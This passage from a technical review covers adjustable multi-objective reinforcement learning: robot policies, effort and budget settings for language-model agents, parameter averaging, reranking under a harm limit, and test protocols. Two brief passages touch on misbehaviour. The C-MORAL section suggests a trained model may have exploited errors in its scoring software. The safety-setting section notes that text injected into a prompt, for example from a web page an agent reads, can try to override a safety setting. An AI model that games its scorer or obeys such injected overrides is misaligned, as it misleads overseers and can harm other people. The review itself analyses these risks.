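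In simulated walking, with full weight on stride length, the robot took 0.79-metre steps and pushes moved it 0.85 metres off its path. With full weight on stability, its steps shortened to 0.42 metres and pushes moved it only 0.23 metres. On both tasks, the single policy performed about as well as policies trained separately for each setting. Li and colleagues also ran it on a physical Unitree G1, where the two extreme settings produced visibly different behaviour on each task, but they report no success rates for those trials.

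*AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi et al., 2025) trains a policy with seven objectives to imitate recorded human movements, both on a simulated humanoid and on a physical two-legged robot with 20 joints. Six objectives measure how closely different aspects of the motion follow the recording, and the seventh rewards smoothness.

The conditioned policy did not fully match a policy trained for a single setting. With equal weights, ordinary PPO learned faster and finished with a higher total reward. Alegre and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with longer training but did not test this.

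In return, they could tune the physical robot without retraining it. At equal weights, its legs shook much more than in simulation, and raising the weight on smoothness reduced the shaking. The robot could also perform a double pirouette, which their earlier fixed-weight controller could not do. This took a high weight on velocity at first to build up the spin, then more weight on smoothness to come out of it. Finding these weights took about a day. Each training run takes about five days, so trying even a few settings by retraining would have taken weeks.

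They then trained a second policy to choose the weights from moment to moment. In simulation, its average joint-angle error was 9.6 degrees, compared with 10.0 degrees for equal weights. Someone who sets limits on the weights should know when a policy like this is changing the weights.

### Ignored inputs and rare settings

A conditioned policy can ignore its input and settle on one behaviour that scores fairly well under most weights. *GraphAllocBench* tests such policies on tasks that resemble city planning, in which an agent divides limited resources among competing demands. On three problems with 100 resources and 100 demands, a network designed for graphs covered the front better than a plain network, with about 3.5 to 4.3 times the hypervolume, but followed its weights less closely. Its *ordering score*, which measures whether an objective's result rises along with its weight, was lower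 on all three problems. On the third, it was 0.54, compared with 0.82 for the plain network. If the benchmark scales this score in the usual way, 0.5 means no relationship.

The four algorithms in the benchmark also failed in different ways. One of them, Pareto set learning, had the highest hypervolume on most problems, but on three problems with five objectives, only 16%, 9% and 22% of its results were non-dominated. For most settings on those three problems, another setting gave a result that was at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Hypervolume doesn't measure this because it ignores dominated results.

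Rewards that start only above a minimum caused trouble too. In one problem, an objective gives no reward until the agent has produced more than five units. Depending on the weights, the agent should produce either well over five or none. Instead it often produced a few units, which used up resources and earned no reward. A network's output tends to change smoothly with its inputs, but here the best amount to produce changes abruptly as the weights change.

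Trade-offs that training rarely includes are another weak point. With two objectives, uniform draws put more than 90% of the weight on a given objective in one episode out of ten. With seven, as in AMOR, they do so in one episode out of a million, and they put more than 50% on it in only one out of 64. An operator who puts all the weight on one objective is therefore relying on the network to extrapolate. Designers can draw extreme weights more often during training, or limit operators to the range that training covered well.

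A weight of exactly zero also causes a problem. Terekhov and Gulcehre found a few poor results near this limit in Deep Sea Treasure, when the agent had no reason to save fuel. Likewise, if all the weight were on deliveries, the courier's fast route would score the same as one worth (10, 0). A small minimum weight on every objective avoids such ties.

Little is known about whether a policy follows its setting in an environment it has not trained in. *GraphAllocBench* trains and tests on each problem separately, so it does not measure this. With the same weights, the AMOR robot's legs shook and it moved less smoothly on the physical machine than in simulation, which suggests that a setting may not carry over. A target return can also become impossible to reach. If fog lowers every margin by 1, the courier can no longer achieve the return of (1, 10) that it used to, and it is unclear what the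 network will do when given that target.

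## Language and image models that can be adjusted after training

Retraining a large model for every trade-off quickly becomes too expensive, and each version needs its own tests and storage. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a language model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, has 552 billion parameters in its main network alone. Small add-on modules called adapters reduce the storage, but the developer still has to train one for each trade-off and may have to start again when users or safety requirements change.

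Developers can avoid this by writing the setting into the model's input, by averaging the parameters of models that were each trained on one objective, or by leaving the model as it is and changing how it generates answers.

### Writing the setting into the prompt

A language model takes text as input, so the chosen trade-off can be written in the prompt. SteerLM (NVIDIA, 2023) does this with supervised learning. One network scores the answers in a training set on attributes such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity. The language model then learns to produce each answer from the question and the scores, and users later ask for the scores they want. Rewards-in-Context (2024) writes scores from reward models into the prompt, then trains the model further on its own answers.

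Both methods resemble Pareto Conditioned Networks and, like them, are unreliable when a user asks for a combination of scores that no answer in the training data had.

Conditional Language Policy, which Google researchers published in 2024, uses reinforcement learning instead. It draws the objectives' weights at random during training, as multi-objective PPO does for robots. These weights can also control how the method blends several sets of parameters that it trains together.

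DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes how the laboratory trained a setting for reasoning effort. A line in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation, gives a number from 1 to 100. During training, the program samples several answers at each of a few effort levels and subtracts a penalty for long reasoning from each answer's reward:

penalty = min(C, k(b) × tokens / L)

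k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b₀)/τ)

Here b is the effort, b₀ is the lowest effort used in training, L is a reference length, and C is a cap on the penalty. The penalty per token starts at k₀ and falls as effort rises, and τ controls how fast it falls.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, L is 10,000 tokens, k is 1 at the current effort level, and the cap is too high to matter. A correct answer with 12,000 tokens of reasoning then scores −0.2 and a wrong one with 1,000 tokens scores −0.1, so training favours the wrong answer. If the effort level is τ points higher, k falls to 0.37 and the scores become 0.56 and −0.04, so training favours the correct answer. The effort level therefore sets the weight on brevity. The program compares answers only with others at the same effort level.

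More effort improved the results on every group of tests:

| Test | Effort 25 | Effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight reasoning benchmarks, average | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.4% | 90.6% |

The higher setting used about 2.5 times as many tokens. Efforts between 60 and 80 gave most of the maximum accuracy with less than half of the tokens used to reach that maximum. Users of DeepSeek's public interface choose between low, high and max, which correspond to efforts of 50, 75 and 100.

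Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory, trained a separate expert for each effort level of its Kimi K3 model and then *distilled* the experts by training one model to imitate them all. According to *Kimi K3* (Kimi, 2026), the model would at first default to maximum effort and get its low and high modes later.

### Keeping an agent within a budget

With an effort level, a user can request more or less work but not an exact amount. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained agents to follow an exact budget, using Qwen3.5 language models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. In AppWorld, the agents write code to carry out requests in simulated apps, and the budget limits tokens, calls to the apps' functions, or steps. In BabyAI, a simple grid world, the budget limits turns. Each agent handles one kind of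 budget in one environment, but the amount varies from task to task. At every turn, the agent sees its total and remaining budget.

Telling an untrained model its budget was not enough to make it finish most tasks in time. With 36 steps allowed, the larger model finished 37% of AppWorld tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. Lamb and colleagues therefore compared ten rewards that depend on the budget with one that depends only on success. The table shows seven of the ten. Its last column gives how far each method's rate of success within budget fell below that of the best method at each budget, in percentage points, averaged across budgets.

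| Reward | What it does | Gap to the best |
|---|---|---|
| Dual | subtracts up to 0.5 for overspending often at this budget and up to 0.5 for overspending by a lot | 2.9 |
| Gate | gives 1 for success within budget and 0 for anything else | 3.3 |
| Linear-Cost | charges for spending from the first action | 3.8 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | subtracts a penalty that grows once the agent overspends | 3.8 |
| Gate-Neg | like Gate, but gives −1 for any overspending | 6.0 |
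| Trunc | stops the attempt when the budget runs out | 7.6 |
| Linear-Mag | lowers the reward in a straight line beyond the budget | 14.0 |

Gate-Neg generally kept agents within budget most often, but its gap in success was 2.7 points larger than Gate's because it leads agents to abandon some tasks that would have succeeded. Suppose an agent close to its limit has a probability p of finishing in time if it carries on, and will overspend otherwise. Under Gate, carrying on is worth p and stopping is worth 0, so the agent should always carry on. Under Gate-Neg, carrying on is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so the agent should stop whenever p is below one half.

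If other software cuts the agent off at the limit, overspending does no extra harm, and Gate or Dual is the better choice because it gets more done. Without a cut-off, Gate-Neg is safer, although no reward produced perfect compliance. Trunc, which cuts agents off during training, did worse than Gate, probably because the agent never learns from what it would have done beyond the limit.

Dual also keeps a separate multiplier for each training budget. With a single multiplier, an agent could exceed tight budgets and compensate by staying under generous ones, much as the courier's careful shifts make up for its fast ones.

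Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual adapted to a tighter step limit by making more function calls per step, about 1.9 with 10 steps allowed compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with 32. The agent trained only on success made about one call per step at both limits. When the budget limited calls instead of steps, the number of calls depended mostly on task difficulty and changed little with the budget. The better rewards also kept their advantage at budgets not used in training and on ASTRA, a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks that the agents had not trained on. Each comparison used one random seed, so small differences between rewards may be due to chance.

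*One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) instead trains a search agent by rewarding correct answers more when they use less of the budget. This bonus counts for more on questions that the agent usually gets right. This approach suits an operator who pays for every search, but someone who has already paid for the whole budget may prefer the agent to use it.

### Saying which properties to improve

A prompt can also name the objectives. In *C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), a language model receives a molecule and an instruction that lists which properties to improve and which to preserve. The researchers used GRPO to train the model, which had already learned from examples of such edits.

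When Gao and colleagues rewarded the plain average of the property scores, the share of successful edits fell from 33.7% to 24.2%. A plain average lets a high score on one property offset a low score on another. A molecule that scores 1 on one property and 0 on another gets 0.5, the same as a molecule that scores 0.5 on both. They switched to the geometric mean, which gives the first molecule 0 and the second 0.5, and the success rate rose to 39.7%. Rescaling the scores so that reaching the target counts equally for every property raised it to 48.9%. On combinations of properties further from the training data, the best rate was 39.5%. The same prediction software scored the molecules in training and in the final test, so some of the gain may come from exploiting the software's errors, and no laboratory experiment checked the results.

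### A slider for images

Image generators usually start from random noise and remove it step by step. Golan, Finkelson and colleagues (2026), in *ParetoSlider*, made three such models adjustable: one that creates images, one that edits them and one that creates video. A small added network receives the weights and adjusts the main model's layers. For the first of these models it has about 7 million parameters, less than 0.5% of the total. Training repeats four steps:

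1. Draw a set of weights for each prompt.
2. Generate a group of images under those weights and score each image on every reward.
3. Normalize each reward within the group, as GDPO does.
4. Compute a separate training loss for each reward, and add up the losses using the weights.

On six GPUs, one pass of training took 17.3 minutes with fixed weights. Making the model adjustable added 0.7 minutes with two rewards and 1.3 minutes with three. Training five fixed models for the same number of passes would take almost five times as long as training one adjustable model.

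Golan and colleagues compared several ways of moving between photorealism and sketch. In the table, "order" is the rank correlation between the requested weights and the measured result, where 1 is perfect. "Largest jump" is the biggest visual difference between neighbouring settings.

| Method | Hypervolume | Order | Largest jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoSlider | 0.024 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.011 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
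| Rewarded Soups (averaged parameters) | 0.010 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| A separate model for each setting | 0.007 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

Using prompts to ask for a more sketch-like image put the results in perfect order, but allowed only a few coarse steps. ParetoSlider's results were also in perfect order in a finer test with 21 settings.

The separate models did worst, even though each had only one trade-off to learn. They were trained on a weighted sum of the rewards, whereas ParetoSlider keeps the rewards apart until the last step. When Golan and colleagues merged the rewards early in the adjustable model too, equal weights gave an almost photorealistic image instead of a blend. Much of ParetoSlider's lead therefore seems to come from how it combines the rewards, and separate models trained the same way might have matched it.

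A Chebyshev rule, which Golan and colleagues applied to training losses, also made the model jump between the two styles. This is consistent with Kubo and colleagues' proof that smooth Chebyshev settings change the result continuously, because the proof concerns the exact best policy for average returns.

### Averaging the parameters

Rewarded Soups, a 2023 method, needs one training run per objective and no further training after that. The developer fine-tunes one copy of the model on each reward and then takes a weighted average of the copies, parameter by parameter:

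θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂

Each θ is the full list of a model's parameters. The user can choose new weights at any time, and the averaged model runs as fast as a single copy.

Averaging the parameters of two networks is not guaranteed to preserve their behaviour, even when both behave identically. For example, suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, and outputs a × b × input. With parameters (1, 1) or (−1, −1), it returns the input unchanged, but with their average, (0, 0), it returns zero for every input. Large networks can also arrive at the same behaviour through very different parameters, and averaging those parameters can destroy it.

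Copies that start from the same pretrained model are more likely to stay close together. In the tiny network, (1, 1) and (1.2, 1) multiply the input by 1 and 1.2, and their average multiplies it by 1.1, which is halfway. Rewarded Soups found that language and image models fine-tuned from a shared start on different rewards usually behaved this way. Averaging is more likely to fail when the copies train for longer or when their rewards pull them further apart.

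Even when averaging produces a working model, the averaging weights don't mean the same thing as the weights in a weighted sum of rewards. Suppose one courier network gives the fast, middle and careful routes scores of 3, 2 and 0, and another gives them 0, 2 and 3. If the scores average along with the parameters, equal weights give 1.5, 2 and 1.5, and the robot takes the middle route. Neither network would choose that route alone, and no weighted sum of rewards would choose it either. With other scores, the average could also favour a bad route that both networks had ranked second.

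Golan and colleagues later compared averaging two specialists with their own method, ParetoSlider. Averaging gave less than half of ParetoSlider's hypervolume, and its blends in the middle of the range were weaker, but it still did better than the separate models for each setting. This is weak evidence about language models, because Golan and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method and used only one pair of styles.

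DeepSeek also merges models, but as a step in training. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the laboratory combines versions from parallel training runs and starts the next run from the result, which improved both performance and token use. Further training can repair any damage from the merging, whereas a user who moves a slider gets the averaged model without further training.

### Choosing among a fixed model's answers

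With a fixed model, the program can generate several answers and return the best one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* calls its version of this LARA. It scores each answer by

r − λc

where r is the output of a reward model for helpfulness, c is the output of a cost model for harm, and λ is a multiplier like the one in Safe RLHF. If one answer has r = 3 and c = 2 and another has r = 1 and c = −2, the program returns the more helpful one when λ is below 0.5 and the less harmful one when λ is above it.

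The developer sets a limit on average cost, and the program finds λ in three steps:

1. Generate 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts, and score them all for helpfulness and harm.
2. Pick a trial value of λ and give each answer a share in proportion to exp((r − λc)/β), where β controls how far the result may move from the original model.
3. Compute the average cost with these shares. If it is above the limit, try a larger λ, and otherwise a smaller one.

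Average cost never rises as λ increases, so the search can halve the remaining range at each step. If the limit changes, the program can reuse the same scored answers. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model when the program picked the best of 20 answers. A lower cost means less harm.

| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
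| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | limit out of reach |

Selection reaches its limit in the last rows. At −4.50, harm counts so heavily that helpfulness hardly affects the choice. At −5.00, even such a heavy weight on harm is not enough, because the program can only return answers that the model produces.

The paper proves that the best policy under the limit draws complete answers in the proportions from step 2, and it treats picking the best of several answers as a way to carry out that policy. Picking the best of 20 does not exactly reproduce those proportions, which may be why the costs came out slightly below the limits. As with Safe RLHF, the limit applies only to the average cost.

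Other methods steer the model while it writes, by adjusting the probability of each next token. With these methods, the same λ has no such guarantee, because adjusting a token correctly would require considering every way the answer could continue. That is impossible in practice, so the program uses a rough estimate. In the paper's tests, all three token-by-token methods produced answers that separate reward and cost models rated as less harmful but also less helpful than the original model's.

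Another theorem bounds the error in λ itself, but it is far too weak to use. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β is 1, and the search covers values of λ from 0 to 2, the theorem is informative only with more than six billion answers per prompt. The evidence that 20 answers are enough comes from the experiments.

Reranking with λ = 0.6 gave the best balance of all the methods that leave the model unchanged, although Safe RLHF did better. But when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, its ratings barely changed between λ = 0, 0.6 and 2. The paper argues that this judge merges helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression of quality, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. This is plausible, but λ may instead mostly change features that affect cost models' scores and not other judges' ratings. Human ratings would help to decide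 between the two explanations.

### Cost, range and precision

| | Setting in the input | Averaged parameters | Reranked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | one run, slightly longer | one run per objective | none |
| Work per reply | one answer | one answer | about 20 answers |
| Range | trade-offs covered in training, and some between them | blends of the specialists | answers the model already gives |
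| Precision | depends on what the model learned | weights have no fixed meaning | average measured cost close to a chosen limit |

Reranking is the cheapest option for a developer who is still experimenting or has few users. With millions of users, generating 20 answers for each reply soon costs more than a training run, so an adjustable model becomes the better choice. Averaging makes most sense when the specialists already exist.

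### Who holds a safety setting

Letting users lower the weight on harmlessness can hurt other people, whereas letting them turn down a model's effort mostly just gives them worse answers. A developer who fixes the weight only has to make sure that one trade-off is safe enough. If users can change it, every setting on offer has to be safe enough, because anyone who wants harmful answers will pick the least safe one. Training a model across the whole range of weights may itself create the problem, because the model is trained to answer harmful requests whenever the weight on harmlessness is low.

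One proposal is to restrict who can change the setting. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) puts a description of the permitted content in the system prompt and lets only authorised people edit it. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how the company's models should behave, ranks OpenAI's rules first, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then the user's. Both depend on the model following the order of priority. Anyone who can get text into the prompt, including the author of a web page that an agent reads, can also try to override a setting written as text.

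Developers can also limit which settings users can choose. DeepSeek's interface offers three of a hundred possible effort levels, and a developer could similarly offer a few tested safety levels. A stricter option is to give users no control over safety, as Surmann and colleagues did with the collision penalty of their simulated car.

With reranking, the developer would fix the harm limit and let users adjust everything else, but the program has to find λ again for each user setting. Suppose λ is 0.6 and a user doubles the weight on helpfulness. The score 2r − 0.6c ranks answers the same way as r − 0.3c, so the change halves the effective multiplier. For the Llama model, that would raise the average cost to about −3.9, above a limit of −4, even though no one changed the safety setting.

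None of these limits holds once people can download the model, because they can write their own system prompt, skip the reranking or average the parameters with any weights they like. A developer who publishes a specialist trained only for helpfulness has already released the least safe model in the range.

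## Testing whether the agent follows the setting

Suppose a fault makes the courier robot take the careful route when its operator gives more weight to deliveries, and the fast route when the operator gives more weight to safety. Across all weights it produces both (10, 1) and (1, 10), so its hypervolume is 19, the same as that of a robot that follows the setting. Its expected utility is also the same, 7.75, because this is calculated from the best policy in the set for each user, even if the robot would run the other one for that user.

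The fault appears once the tester scores the route that the robot really takes at each weight. At a deliveries weight of 0.75, the reversed robot takes the careful route and scores 3.25, where the fast route would have scored 7.75. Averaging these scores over all weights gives the *delivered utility*:

| Robot | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Delivered utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its weights | 19 | 7.75 | 7.75 |
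| Does the reverse | 19 | 7.75 | 3.25 |
| Always takes fast | 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Delivered utility is not a complete test either. If a route worth (8, 8) existed, a robot that always took it would deliver 8 at every weight. That is more than the obedient robot delivers with the fast and careful routes, yet the operator would have no control over the robot that always took the (8, 8) route.

### Three games and thirty settings

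De las Heras Molins and colleagues found the same blind spot in trained agents. They used three games with three objectives each: Tetris, a version of Snake with many competing snakes, and a MOBA (a battle game between two teams of five). They compared a preference-conditioned agent, trained with multi-objective PPO, against two agents that did not receive the weights as input. One was trained with the same algorithm and the other with ordinary PPO on a single reward. For each algorithm and game, they trained 30 agents, selected the best runs by game performance and return, and tested them at 30 evenly spread sets of weights.

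| Game | Hypervolume, PPO | Hypervolume, conditioned | Expected utility, PPO | Expected utility, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | 1.33 | 0.37 | 2.31 | 1.69 |
| Snake | 1.17 | 1.02 | 1.99 | 1.97 |
| Tetris | 0.13 | 0.43 | 5.68 | 5.82 |

PPO scored higher than the conditioned agent in two of the three games, although an operator cannot steer it. In the MOBA game, its hypervolume was almost the maximum on the scale used (1.1³, or about 1.33), so it came close to the best measured result on every objective. An operator would therefore do better with PPO than with the conditioned agent at almost any weights. Hypervolume correctly reflects this difference in skill, but it does not measure whether an agent responds to its operator, which only the weaker agent does.

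Some earlier work measured control by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when the returns are in the same proportion as the weights. According to de las Heras Molins and colleagues, *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is one example. In Snake, the measure didn't distinguish the conditioned agent from PPO, since both scored 0.78. It also can't show which objective an agent favours too much. At equal weights, the courier's fast and careful routes both score 0.77, though the fast route leans towards deliveries and the careful one towards safety.

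Cosine similarity also treats the weights as a requested ratio of results, which a weighted sum does not. At a deliveries weight of 0.6, the middle route (6, 4) has a cosine similarity of 1, and the fast route has 0.88. But the weighted sum is 6.4 for the fast route and 5.2 for the middle route, so a robot trained on weighted sums should take the fast route.

In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) train for the ratio directly by penalising the distance between the rewards and the weights. In a small game about fishing and gathering wood, their agent's results stayed close to the requested ratios, while agents trained on weighted sums mostly let one objective dominate. He, Yang and colleagues count this as a failure to follow the preferences. But specialising in one objective can be the best way to maximise a weighted sum, so a fair test has to use the same meaning of the setting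 as the training did.

### Rank correlation

The measure that de las Heras Molins and colleagues recommend for weights is Spearman's rank correlation, calculated separately for each objective. The tester ranks the settings by the weight on that objective, ranks them again by the return on it, and computes

ρ = covariance of the two rankings / (standard deviation of the first × standard deviation of the second)

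A value of 1 means that every increase in the weight raised the return, −1 means that every increase lowered it, and values near 0 mean that there was no consistent order. If five settings give perfectly ordered returns except that two neighbours are swapped, ρ is 0.9. The conditioned agents had these values:

| Game | Objective | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | clearing several lines at once | 0.87 |
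| Tetris | dropping pieces quickly | 0.73 |
| Tetris | rotating pieces | 0.70 |
| MOBA | gaining experience | 0.74 |
| MOBA | staying alive | 0.52 |
| MOBA | destroying towers | 0.06 |
| Snake | avoiding collisions | 0.96 |
| Snake | eating food | −0.16 |
| Snake | eating other snakes' remains | −0.66 |

In Tetris, all three weights worked. In the MOBA game, the weight on towers had practically no consistent effect. In Snake, raising the weight on eating remains usually made the snake eat fewer of them.

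The objectives are worth reporting separately. In Snake, the operator has excellent control over collisions, but changing the weight for remains has the opposite of the intended effect. The three Snake values average 0.05, which makes the agent look as if it ignores its weights. The *ordering score* in *GraphAllocBench* averages over objectives and would hide these differences.

### When a return should rise with its weight

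De las Heras Molins and colleagues suggest that a badly designed reward causes the negative value in Snake, but an agent that behaves correctly can also produce a negative value.

Suppose the courier has a third objective, battery life, and the fast route is also the shortest. Fast is now worth (10, 1, 9) and careful (1, 10, 1). With weights of 0.1 on deliveries, 0.1 on safety and 0.8 on battery, fast scores 8.3 and careful 1.9. With weights of 0.3, 0.7 and 0, fast scores 3.7 and careful 7.3. The weight on deliveries has tripled, yet the robot correctly goes from 10 deliveries to 1, because fast had scored higher mainly due to the weight on battery life.

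Something similar may have happened in Snake. A snake that crashes early has little time to eat, so the amount of remains it eats may depend mainly on the weight given to avoiding collisions. When three weights sum to one and vary over all combinations, any two of them have a correlation of about −0.5. An objective whose score depended only on the collision weight would therefore have a correlation of about −0.5 with its own weight, not far from the −0.66 in the table. The dial is still misleading, but the remedy would be to explain or redesign it, and more training might not help.

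The problem disappears if the tester raises one weight while the others keep their proportions. An agent that is exactly optimal for a weighted sum then never loses return on the objective whose weight rises. Let v be the return on that objective, α its weight, and u the weighted average of the other returns. The agent maximises αv + (1 − α)u, which is the same as maximising u plus v times α/(1 − α). As α rises, v counts for more relative to u, so giving up some v for more u cannot become worthwhile if it wasn't before. If the return clearly falls during such a sweep, either the agent is not exactly optimal or chance has distorted the measurement.

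An objective's return does not have to rise whenever its weight does, however. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the best achievable weighted return is a convex, piecewise linear function of the weights, so its graph is made of straight pieces and bends only upwards where they meet. For the courier, the graph is a V with its lowest point at a weight of 0.5. The same policy can remain best along each straight piece, so the returns on the individual objectives stay flat there and jump at the bends.

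A courier that follows the setting perfectly gets a ρ of only about 0.87, because half of its settings tie at 1 delivery and the other half tie at 10. The tester also shouldn't expect to see the middle route, because it doesn't score highest under any weights.

Plateaus may also come from training, as when the behavior of Liu and colleagues' models barely changed at a lower weight on short answers. A flat curve can therefore mean that no better trade-off exists nearby or that the agent has failed to learn one. Training a separate policy for one setting on the plateau can show which is true. If that policy does clearly better, a better trade-off exists and the adjustable agent failed to learn it.

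### Responsiveness and leakage

An agent's results can be in the right order across settings and still barely differ. He et al. tested adjustable language models at 11 settings between humour and helpfulness. They measured the ordering with Kendall's correlation, which compares the number of pairs in the right order with the number in the wrong order. Their method and Rewarded Soups, which averages the parameters of specialised models, both scored a perfect 1.00. But the average distance between results was 1.44 for their method and 1.01 for Rewarded Soups, so their method gave users a wider range to choose from.

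Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, therefore measure the size of the response as well. They trained simulated humanoids to walk with five adjustable style objectives: low energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. A separate reward for following the commanded movement always had the same weight. In each sweep they raised one style weight from 0.05 to 0.95 in 15 even steps and kept the other four equal. With returns scaled from 0 to 1, they calculated:

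- *responsiveness*: the average slope of an objective's return as its own weight rises
- *leakage*: the average size of the slopes of the other objectives during the same sweep
- *selectivity*: average responsiveness divided by average leakage
- *rank accuracy*: the share of pairs of settings in which the higher weight gave the higher return

They compared several ways of training the policy, which differ in when the program combines the objectives. With rewards it does so at the very start, with advantages later, and with losses later still. PCGrad combines the gradients after removing the parts that conflict. The robots trained in two software frameworks, ProtoMotions and MimicKit, with three training runs per method:

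| Framework | Combined | Responsiveness | Leakage | Selectivity | Hypervolume | Task reward | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions | rewards | 0.45 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 7.4% |
| ProtoMotions | advantages | 0.23 | 0.11 | 2.16 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 8.0% |
| ProtoMotions | losses | 0.23 | 0.11 | 2.04 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 7.9% |
| ProtoMotions | gradients (PCGrad) | 0.23 | 0.11 | 2.07 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 8.4% |
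| MimicKit | rewards | 0.51 | 0.40 | 1.27 | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.34% |
| MimicKit | advantages | 0.49 | 0.35 | 1.39 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.25% |
| MimicKit | losses | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.42 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.32% |

In ProtoMotions, combining the rewards first rather than later doubled responsiveness but also made the objectives interfere more with one another (leakage). In MimicKit, combining later again gave less leakage and a higher hypervolume. The result was similar on a second MimicKit task, with changing directions and speeds. Selectivity there was 1.50 with either method that combines later and 1.32 when the rewards were combined first.

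The precise policies in ProtoMotions earned only about half as much task reward, which is a serious weakness. A robot that moves less in every respect will also leak less. Their control was also uneven. When the program combined advantages, responsiveness was 0.58 for foot clearance but only 0.01 for smoothness, where rank accuracy was 0.53, about what chance would give. An operator therefore could not have used the setting to make the robot walk more smoothly.

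Huang and colleagues also tried a driving simulator with nine objectives and report a broadly similar pattern. But the best responsiveness there was 0.026, so sweeping a weight across its range changed the result by about 2% of the scale. The policy that achieved this also had the most leakage. Because these agents hardly followed their weights, they are poor evidence about how best to train steerable ones.

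### What the slopes leave out

With evenly spaced weights, the average of the slopes between neighbouring settings equals the slope from the first setting to the last, because the 13 settings in between cancel out. If arm swing collapsed midway through a sweep of foot clearance and recovered by the end, the computed leakage would be zero, but a plot of the whole curve would show the collapse.

Some of the measured leakage is also what the operator asked for. Raising one weight from 0.05 to 0.95 lowers each of the other four from about 0.24 to 0.01, so performance on those four objectives should drop. If every objective responded linearly and only to its own weight, the leakage would be a quarter of the responsiveness and the selectivity would be 4. With only two objectives, the selectivity would be 1, the same as the obedient courier's.

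In ProtoMotions, this effect would explain about 0.11 of the 0.29 leakage with combined rewards, and 0.06 of the 0.11 leakage with combined advantages. It may explain more with combined rewards, because most of those objectives responded mainly at low weights, and the other four weights fall through that range.

Rank accuracy has a different weakness, which is that it counts ties as errors. On a 15-step sweep, the obedient courier makes 1 delivery at seven settings and 10 at the other eight. Its results differ in the right direction for only 56 of the 105 pairs of settings, so its rank accuracy is 0.53. An agent whose results varied purely by chance would get about 0.5. Rank accuracy therefore underrates an agent trained on weighted sums when the correct behaviour is to switch abruptly from one result to another as the setting changes.

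To show that their policies had not collapsed into a single behaviour, Huang and colleagues note that a policy stuck at 0.5 on every objective would have a hypervolume of only about 0.03. This check is weak, because a policy stuck at 0.8 would have a hypervolume of 0.33, higher than any in the table. Their sweeps are much better evidence that the robots respond to the setting. Huang and colleagues also call delivered utility "expected utility", so their figures are not comparable with those of papers that pick the best policy for each weight.

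### When to combine the objectives

In theory, combining rewards and combining advantages should give the same update. An advantage is a difference between returns, so the weighted sum of the separate advantages equals the advantage calculated from the weighted sum of the rewards. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) proves this for when the program does not rescale the objectives separately. The large gap in ProtoMotions must therefore come from practical details, such as rescaling or errors in the predicted returns. Huang and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

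Combining losses differs from combining advantages because of a safeguard in PPO called *clipping*. Once an update has changed an action's probability by more than a set amount, often 20%, PPO stops pushing it further in the same direction. Suppose an action has an advantage of 6 on deliveries and −4 on safety, each weighted 0.5. At first, both methods push its probability up with a strength of 3 − 2 = 1. Once the probability has risen by 25%, a program that combines advantages stops pushing, because its total push is upward. A program that combines losses stops only the push from deliveries, so the push of −2 from safety lowers the probability again.

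Ambadkar and colleagues argue that combining the objectives late, by adding their losses rather than their advantages, preserves information. In their experiments, the objectives' gradients conflicted in 36% to 53% of training steps, and adding the advantages early cancelled up to 65% of their total size. However, a weighted sum is meant to produce much of this cancellation, and adding the losses cancels opposing gradients just as completely until clipping takes effect.

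Their method, D³PO, nevertheless reached almost twice the hypervolume of its best competitor on a two-objective humanoid with the same amount of experience (4.03 against 2.08, in units of 100,000). When the researchers combined the advantages early, the humanoid's results collapsed to a single point. But Huang and colleagues found almost no difference between combining advantages and combining losses, so the benefit seems to depend on the task or on the rest of the method.

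D³PO also has a training term that makes the agent's actions differ more when the weights differ more. This discourages the agent from ignoring the weights, but the reversed courier would satisfy the term as well as the obedient one, because the term specifies only how much the actions should differ, not in which direction. Ambadkar and colleagues report only hypervolume, expected utility and sparsity, so their results do not show how well D³PO follows its weights.

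### A test protocol

A tester can check an adjustable agent in this order:

1. Sweep each weight from low to high while the others keep their proportions.
2. Record every objective at every setting.
3. Check the main task and count failures at every setting.
4. Change the setting in the middle of an episode.
5. Try settings that training left out.
6. Count constraint violations per episode.

The sweep should use several training runs as well as several episodes per setting, because two agents trained in the same way may respond differently. It should also use the version of the policy that people will run. Where the results jump, testing extra settings nearby will show whether the agent's behavior changes abruptly or just quickly.

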